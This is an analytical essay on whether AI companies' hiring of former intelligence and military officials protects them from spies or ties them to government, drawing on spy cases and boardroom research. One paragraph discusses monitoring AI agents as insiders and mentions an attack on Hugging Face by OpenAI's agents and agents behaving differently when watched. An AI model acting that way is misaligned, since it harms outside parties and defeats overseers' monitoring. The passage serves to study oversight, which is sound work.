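Technology executives have also joined the military. In June 2025, while Driscoll was Secretary, the Army created Detachment 201 and commissioned four of them into it as part-time lieutenant colonels. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI who was advising a newer AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted their advice on adopting new technology and let them stay at their companies.

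For military officers, the one-year ban in section 207 and the lobbying limits in section 1045 start at brigadier general, two grades above the executives' rank. An executive who left the detachment could therefore go straight back to lobbying the Army, except on contracts and other specific matters he had worked on or been responsible for there.

Conflict-of-interest rules also bar the executives, while they serve, from taking part in government decisions that would affect their own companies' finances. The rules should keep an OpenAI executive from choosing between OpenAI and Google for a contract. It is less clear how they would apply to broad advice that the Army should use more AI, which would help OpenAI, Meta, Palantir and their competitors.

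## Do these hires protect a company or tie it to the government?

OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll mainly to work with governments and Aristedes Mahairas mainly to guard its people and offices, yet people tend to argue about such hires as if they were all alike. Defenders say that security veterans protect a company from spies, and critics say that they tie it to the government. The same person could do both, or neither if the executives ignore them. Evidence from outside the AI companies bears on most of the premises behind these claims. Intelligence agencies have had traitors of their own, and researchers have studied many companies that put former officials or computer experts on their boards.

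### The argument for protection

The argument that security veterans protect a company has four premises:

1. Foreign states are trying to steal what the company has.
2. Veterans know ways to stop them that the company's other staff do not.
3. Their jobs give them the power to put this knowledge into practice.
4. The rest of the staff comply.

There is little reason to doubt that foreign states are interested in AI companies. Few public cases establish that a state was responsible, and neither the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI nor the recorder in its conference room does. But a competent intelligence service would rarely be exposed, so the scarcity of confirmed cases isn't very reassuring. The other three premises are more doubtful.

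### The agencies' own insiders

One test of whether veterans know how to stop an insider is how well their former employers have done it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow for about nine years before his arrest in 1994. Graves (2026) writes in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that Ames lived far beyond his visible means and passed his polygraph (lie-detector) tests. A Senate committee found that his colleagues had missed, mishandled or explained away the warning signs. Robert Hanssen spied for more than two decades while working in the FBI's counterintelligence branch, so he knew what his colleagues were looking for.

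Kim Philby, a Soviet spy, had an even better view because he headed the section of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, that worked against Soviet intelligence. All three men understood how their employers looked for traitors. When a company hires more investigators, more people know where it looks, so it needs someone to monitor the investigators too.

Edward Snowden, by contrast, gave his documents to journalists and acted from conviction. As a contractor with a clearance and a system administrator's broad access, he could copy an enormous number of files that his work did not require. A background check would have had trouble predicting the leak, but tighter limits on access might have prevented much of it.

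Routine monitoring did not catch Hanssen, Ames or Snowden in time. Snowden identified himself. According to Graves, the FBI identified Hanssen only after it got evidence from a Russian source, while a financial investigation, reports from sources and a multi-agency inquiry exposed Ames.

An AI company can do very little of this. It has no source inside Russian or Chinese intelligence, and it can't look through an employee's bank account without permission. The methods that finally worked belong to governments, and officers lose access to them when they retire. A veteran can still recognise a suspicious pattern and persuade a former colleague to take it seriously, but much of the protection then comes from the same government ties that the critics object to.

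### What the failures taught

Defenders of these hires can argue that the agencies learned from being betrayed. After Ames, Congress required people with access to classified information to let investigators see their financial records. After Hanssen, who had never taken a polygraph while at the FBI, the bureau tested far more of its staff. Within weeks of Snowden's first leaks, Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, announced a two-person rule to stop system administrators from moving sensitive data alone. Someone who worked at an agency during these reforms would know why each rule exists and how people try to get around it.

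The reply is good, but some of the lessons were better than others. The FBI expanded its use of polygraph tests, even though Ames had passed them. The two-person rule is more useful because it doesn't require anyone to judge a colleague's character. OpenAI applies the same principle by requiring several people to approve access to model weights.

But OpenAI described that control before it appointed Paul Nakasone, and RAND has published long lists of similar measures, so the technical lessons of these failures are no longer special knowledge. Veterans' remaining advantage is probably the skill that comes from practice, such as questioning a frightened employee without driving them away, or running an inquiry without alerting the suspect.

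The famous traitors are also a biased sample, because agencies do not publish lists of the foreign agents they turned away at the first interview or the officers who reported a recruitment attempt and stayed loyal. It seems most likely that the agencies' defences are far better than an AI company's, even though they have failed badly several times. The Ames and Hanssen cases are a good reason to doubt anyone who promises that a former spy-catcher will keep spies out, but not to conclude that the spy-catcher has nothing to teach.

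### Cleared staff and AI researchers

However well these methods work inside an agency, they depend on staff who have agreed to intrusive rules. People with clearances report their debts and foreign contacts, and they can go to prison for lying on the forms. Many have to submit anything they write about their work for review, even after they leave. Federal law bars most private employers from requiring a polygraph test, but that may be the least important tool companies lack, since Aldrich Ames passed his tests while spying for the Soviet Union.

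An AI researcher in California can quit and immediately join a competitor, because the state does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Trade-secret law still applies, but it is hard to enforce against an idea in someone's head. A security chief who makes work unpleasant therefore risks driving away the people who know the secrets. An AI company also has to sell its product to the public and let outsiders test it, so it cannot make secrecy the default as a government agency can.

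Some controls, such as expiring permissions and blocked connections, need little cooperation from employees. Rules about conversation, personal phones and reporting a strange approach from a foreign official depend more on compliance. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 suggests that staff and management did not even agree on what those rules were. A veteran who is used to colleagues with security clearances may overestimate how many people will follow a rule because someone in authority announced it.

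An intelligence background could be more useful than it first appears for a newer problem, monitoring AI agents. Graves argues that an AI system with trusted access resembles a human insider and that counterintelligence officers should treat it as one. They would check which data each agent had touched and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. They would also re-examine it periodically, as agencies re-investigate people with clearances. Her proposed officer works inside an intelligence agency, but AI developers have the same problem, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed. They too would benefit from the habit of assuming that an agent may behave differently because it is being monitored. But much of this work needs machine-learning expertise that a former FBI agent is unlikely to have, because researchers can pause, copy and partly inspect a model, which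 no agency can do to an officer.

### How much an expert director can do

A director's expertise protects a company only if the director can act on it. The closest evidence on directors like Nakasone comes from research on cybersecurity expertise in ordinary boardrooms. *Inexpert Supervision*, a study based on interviews with 20 directors and with 18 cybersecurity executives and consultants who support boards, found that directors without expertise often asked superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?" or whether the latest attack in the news could happen to them. Some relied on the head of security, whose work they were supposed to oversee, to teach them how to oversee it. They were also worse at noticing when a report left out bad news. The study concludes that their oversight was mostly symbolic, even when they were sincere and did the same things as expert directors.

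This supports having someone like Nakasone on a board, particularly one that depends on management's briefings. But the study relies on what people said, and many of those who thought boards needed more experts were experts themselves or consultants to boards. It did not measure whether companies with expert directors lost less data.

Jeffrey Proudfoot and Stuart Madnick came to a different conclusion in Harvard Business Review (2026), after interviews with more than 75 directors and executives who deal with boards. They think adding security experts to the board is the wrong use of effort, because the field changes so fast that even expert directors struggle to keep up. They say boards should concentrate on choosing strong security executives and watching how they perform in a crisis. On this view, OpenAI's choice of Mahairas or Dane Stuckey mattered more than its choice of Nakasone, though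 Nakasone could still help to judge them because he has supervised many security officials.

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* uses regressions to relate the share of directors with an IT-related degree to the number of breaches at 3,811 listed American companies from 2010 to 2021 (22,106 company-years). The share had no statistically significant relation to the total number of breaches or to the number involving malware. But an increase of one standard deviation in the share was associated with fewer breaches of three types that depend heavily on human error: 6 per cent fewer from phishing, 5.5 per cent fewer from misconfigured systems and 7.5 per cent fewer from unauthorised access.

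The pattern makes sense, because a director can more easily encourage people to be careful than repair software. It is also relevant to AI companies, since a misconfigured system caused one of Anthropic's leaks. But directors with IT degrees were so rare in the sample that one standard deviation in their share of board seats is about one percentage point, much less than one person. Taken literally, the estimates imply that one IT graduate on a board of ten would cut phishing breaches by more than half. That is hard to believe, so the direction of the result is probably more reliable than its size.

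In *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, Frank examined 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches, and found that most kinds of board expertise were associated with more breaches. Frank attributes this to companies often adding experts after an attack. After controlling for fixed differences between companies, Frank found fewer breaches where the board had a cybersecurity committee. OpenAI fits the pattern of adding experts after an attack, since it appointed Nakasone about a year after a hacker stole details from its internal forum. Comparing OpenAI with a company that had never been hacked could therefore give the false impression that appointing a general leads to intrusions.

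The chief executive's background also seems to matter. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* examined breaches from 2005 to 2017 and found fewer at companies whose chief executives had IT expertise. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, a study of Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018, found that a chief executive's IT experience and a board's ties to technology firms reduced the risk of a breach more in larger companies than in smaller ones. Each also had a stronger effect when combined with the other, presumably because a director's advice is more useful when the chief executive understands it and wants to act on it.

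These findings apply only loosely to OpenAI. An IT degree is very different from experience running the NSA, and the leaders of AI companies already know a lot about computers. The studies also count only breaches that companies discovered and reported, so they would miss a foreign state copying a model's weights undetected. The research makes it plausible that an informed director helps a little to prevent breaches caused by everyday carelessness, but it provides almost no evidence about whether one can keep out a determined government.

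### The argument that they tie the company to the government

The critics' argument needs three premises:

1. Former officials keep the loyalties and contacts of their old jobs.
2. They influence the company's decisions.
3. The decisions they influence favour the state over users or staff.

Former officials keep their contacts when they change jobs, at least for a while. Their loyalties are harder to observe, but some evidence suggests that military service has a lasting effect on how people manage. In their 2015 paper *Military CEOs*, Efraim Benmelech and Carola Frydman studied large American companies between 1980 and 2006. Some generations were much more likely than others to have served, and they used this difference to help separate the effect of service from the kind of person who volunteers. Chief executives who had served invested less, did better when their industry was in trouble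 and were up to 70 per cent less likely to be involved in corporate fraud.

Pavićević and Keil later studied 865 listed American companies from 2010 to 2020. According to ScienceBlog, they found that boards with directors who had served in the military were more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results. If that applied to Nakasone, Sam Altman would find him harder to ignore.

Neither study measured whether these people favoured the government. Caution and a belief in accountability could lead someone to refuse an old colleague's improper request as easily as to grant a proper one. Many of Benmelech and Frydman's subjects served briefly when they were young, whereas Nakasone spent his whole career in the Army. A long career might create stronger loyalties, though not necessarily to the current leadership, since former officers backed Anthropic against the Pentagon.

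Both arguments assume that the former official has influence. A critic can't easily claim that Nakasone has little influence over efforts to stop theft but a lot over surveillance, and a defender can't easily claim the opposite. The critic could reasonably reply that executives have more reason to resist advice about security than advice about government customers, because security controls cost money and slow research while government customers bring money in. Someone with only modest influence might therefore do little to improve security and still help move the company towards the agencies.

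"Favouring the state" can also mean several things. A veteran may share the agencies' outlook and think the company should help them. Or the veteran may help win contracts, which primarily benefits the company and may or may not harm anyone. The company may also have appointed the veteran mainly to convince customers or officials that it takes security seriously. Only a shared outlook comes close to what Snowden feared when he attacked Nakasone's appointment, but most of the research is about contracts.

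### Connected directors and government contracts

*Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) studies listed companies around the American elections of 1994, when control of both houses of Congress changed hands. The elections are useful because they changed the value of connections that companies already had. Companies whose directors had ties to the winning party had a large and significant increase in government contracts afterwards, while companies tied to the losing party had a large decrease. The results held after controlling for industry and other company characteristics.

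The study concerns ties to a political party, so its findings may not apply to a career officer such as Nakasone, who ran the NSA under presidents of both parties. They are more applicable to Driscoll, a political appointee.

*The Lion's Share* (Ağca and Igan, 2015) examined companies' defence connections during the rise in military spending that followed the attacks of September 2001. Its data contained about 87,000 observations, nearly 32,000 of them defence contracts. Contracts almost doubled in size for companies that lobbied or had a director connected to the armed forces, and grew by less than 10 per cent for the others. A company counted as connected if a director had worked in the armed forces or had sat on another board with someone who had. Even under this loose definition, fewer than 1 per cent of the defence sample had a connection, so the result for directors depends on a small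 group.

The 2015 paper said causality ran from connections to contracts, but the later published version of *The Lion's Share* says the data do not identify a causal link. It found the association mainly among companies less able to support the Pentagon efficiently, and where contracts received less scrutiny. OpenAI is one of very few companies that can supply a leading model, so it has less need of favours. But secret work gets little public scrutiny, so connections may matter more there.

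*Political Connections and Government Contracting* (Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov, 2024) gives the largest estimates, based on contracts that 27 countries awarded between 2009 and 2017. Companies that employed a former worker of the awarding government as a manager or director won contracts worth about 31 per cent more. In defence, employing someone from the awarding country's military was associated with an increase of about 40 per cent. The figure was 88 per cent for people who had held high rank and 26 per cent for those from lower ranks. To test whether the connections caused these increases, the researchers looked at what happened when connected people died or retired, and the main findings held.

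Applying the 88 per cent to Nakasone or Driscoll would be a mistake, because the effect of connections was much smaller in countries with more effective governments. A one-standard-deviation increase in effectiveness reduced the gain from about 63 per cent to 9 per cent. The connection also had to be with the country awarding the contract, so OpenAI would need to hire someone with Polish connections to get the advantage that Cumming and colleagues measured in Poland. Driscoll would count as a connection in Washington, where the law now limits whom he may lobby. He is free to lobby in Warsaw and Kyiv, but he would not count as a connection there.

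They also found that contracts won through connections tended to reduce a company's value in richer countries and distorted its investment, especially at local firms. One possible reason is that such companies spend scarce resources on winning government work and miss better opportunities. For an AI company, that might mean assigning good engineers to a classified project when its own security needed them. Close ties to the government would then harm the company even if nobody had betrayed its users.

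Companies choose their directors, which complicates all these studies. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Countering Political Risk With Board Appointments* (2025), an increase of one standard deviation in a company's political risk raised its likelihood of appointing a politically connected director by 7.7 per cent, and companies facing such risk preferred people with federal experience. So when a company has a connected director and a lot of government business, the business may have come first, as it did with Driscoll at OpenAI and with Anthropic's advisory council.

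### Keith Alexander at Amazon

The closest earlier case to Nakasone's is Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA from 2005 to 2014 and joined Amazon's board in September 2020. Snowden objected to that appointment too. Alexander was in charge when Snowden took the documents, and he then had to fix the weaknesses behind this disastrous insider leak. That experience could be seen as a qualification for the board or as a reason not to appoint him.

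Amazon's cloud-computing contract with the NSA can also be read both ways. News emerged in 2021 that the NSA had chosen Amazon for the contract, worth up to $10 billion. Microsoft protested, and the Government Accountability Office, which hears such complaints, found fault with how the NSA had judged the bids. The NSA reconsidered and chose Amazon again in 2022. A critic would point out that Alexander, who used to run the NSA, was on Amazon's board. But Amazon was the largest cloud provider and had been doing similar work for the CIA since 2013, seven years before Alexander joined. There is no public evidence that he had any part in the award.

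There is also no public evidence that he gave the NSA access to Amazon's customers. This is only slight evidence against the idea that having a former NSA director on the board leads to mass surveillance, because secret cooperation would probably stay secret.

Nakasone's case is more sensitive than Alexander's for two reasons. Alexander had been out of government for more than six years when he joined Amazon, while Nakasone joined OpenAI about four months after leaving the NSA, when many of the people he had supervised were still in their jobs. People also tell a chatbot things they would not tell a shop. Alexander's cybersecurity company, IronNet, went bankrupt in 2023. Companies fail for many reasons, but having run the NSA evidently does not guarantee that someone can sell cyber defence to businesses, and hiring a famous name may not solve a company's security problems.

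### Outlook, contracts or signal

Investors appear to value a connected director before that person has done anything. *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2009) found that S&P 500 companies' share prices rose abnormally after they announced the nomination of a politically connected person to their board. Investors might have been responding to the signal itself or to the contracts they expected to follow, and the price alone doesn't show which. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when it appointed Nakasone, so nobody can repeat the test on him. Researchers could repeat it with Anthropic's next appointment, now that its shares are trading.

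The three explanations would leave different traces:

| Explanation | What would support it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Shared outlook | The company contests fewer government demands for user data after the veteran gains authority, even where no contract is at stake, and minutes record the veteran arguing for this | No minutes, and no before-and-after comparison for OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Access to contracts | Awards rise after the hire, mainly from the veteran's old department, and fall when the veteran leaves | OpenAI's main Pentagon agreements came after Nakasone joined and before Driscoll did, and nobody has tied either man to them |
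| Signal | Customers or officials respond to the announcement itself, while executives seldom consult the veteran afterwards | OpenAI appointed Nakasone weeks after its safety leaders had resigned in public, but how often executives consult him is unknown |

The explanations can overlap, but they call for different remedies. A general whom OpenAI wanted for his reputation might also have strong views, and an adviser who shares the agencies' outlook might also be good at selling to them. Limits on lobbying address efforts to win contracts, but they don't affect a director who sincerely believes that the company should cooperate. Publishing how many government demands a company receives and how many it contests would reveal more about its outlook, although the numbers could also change because of a new law or a different kind of request.

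Hiring a former official as a signal is the least worrying possibility for users, because the official needs no influence over the company, but it is more worrying for anyone relying on the company's security. If OpenAI's customers relaxed because a former NSA director joined its board, while any engineer with ordinary access could still search most of the company's code, the appointment made them feel safer than they were.
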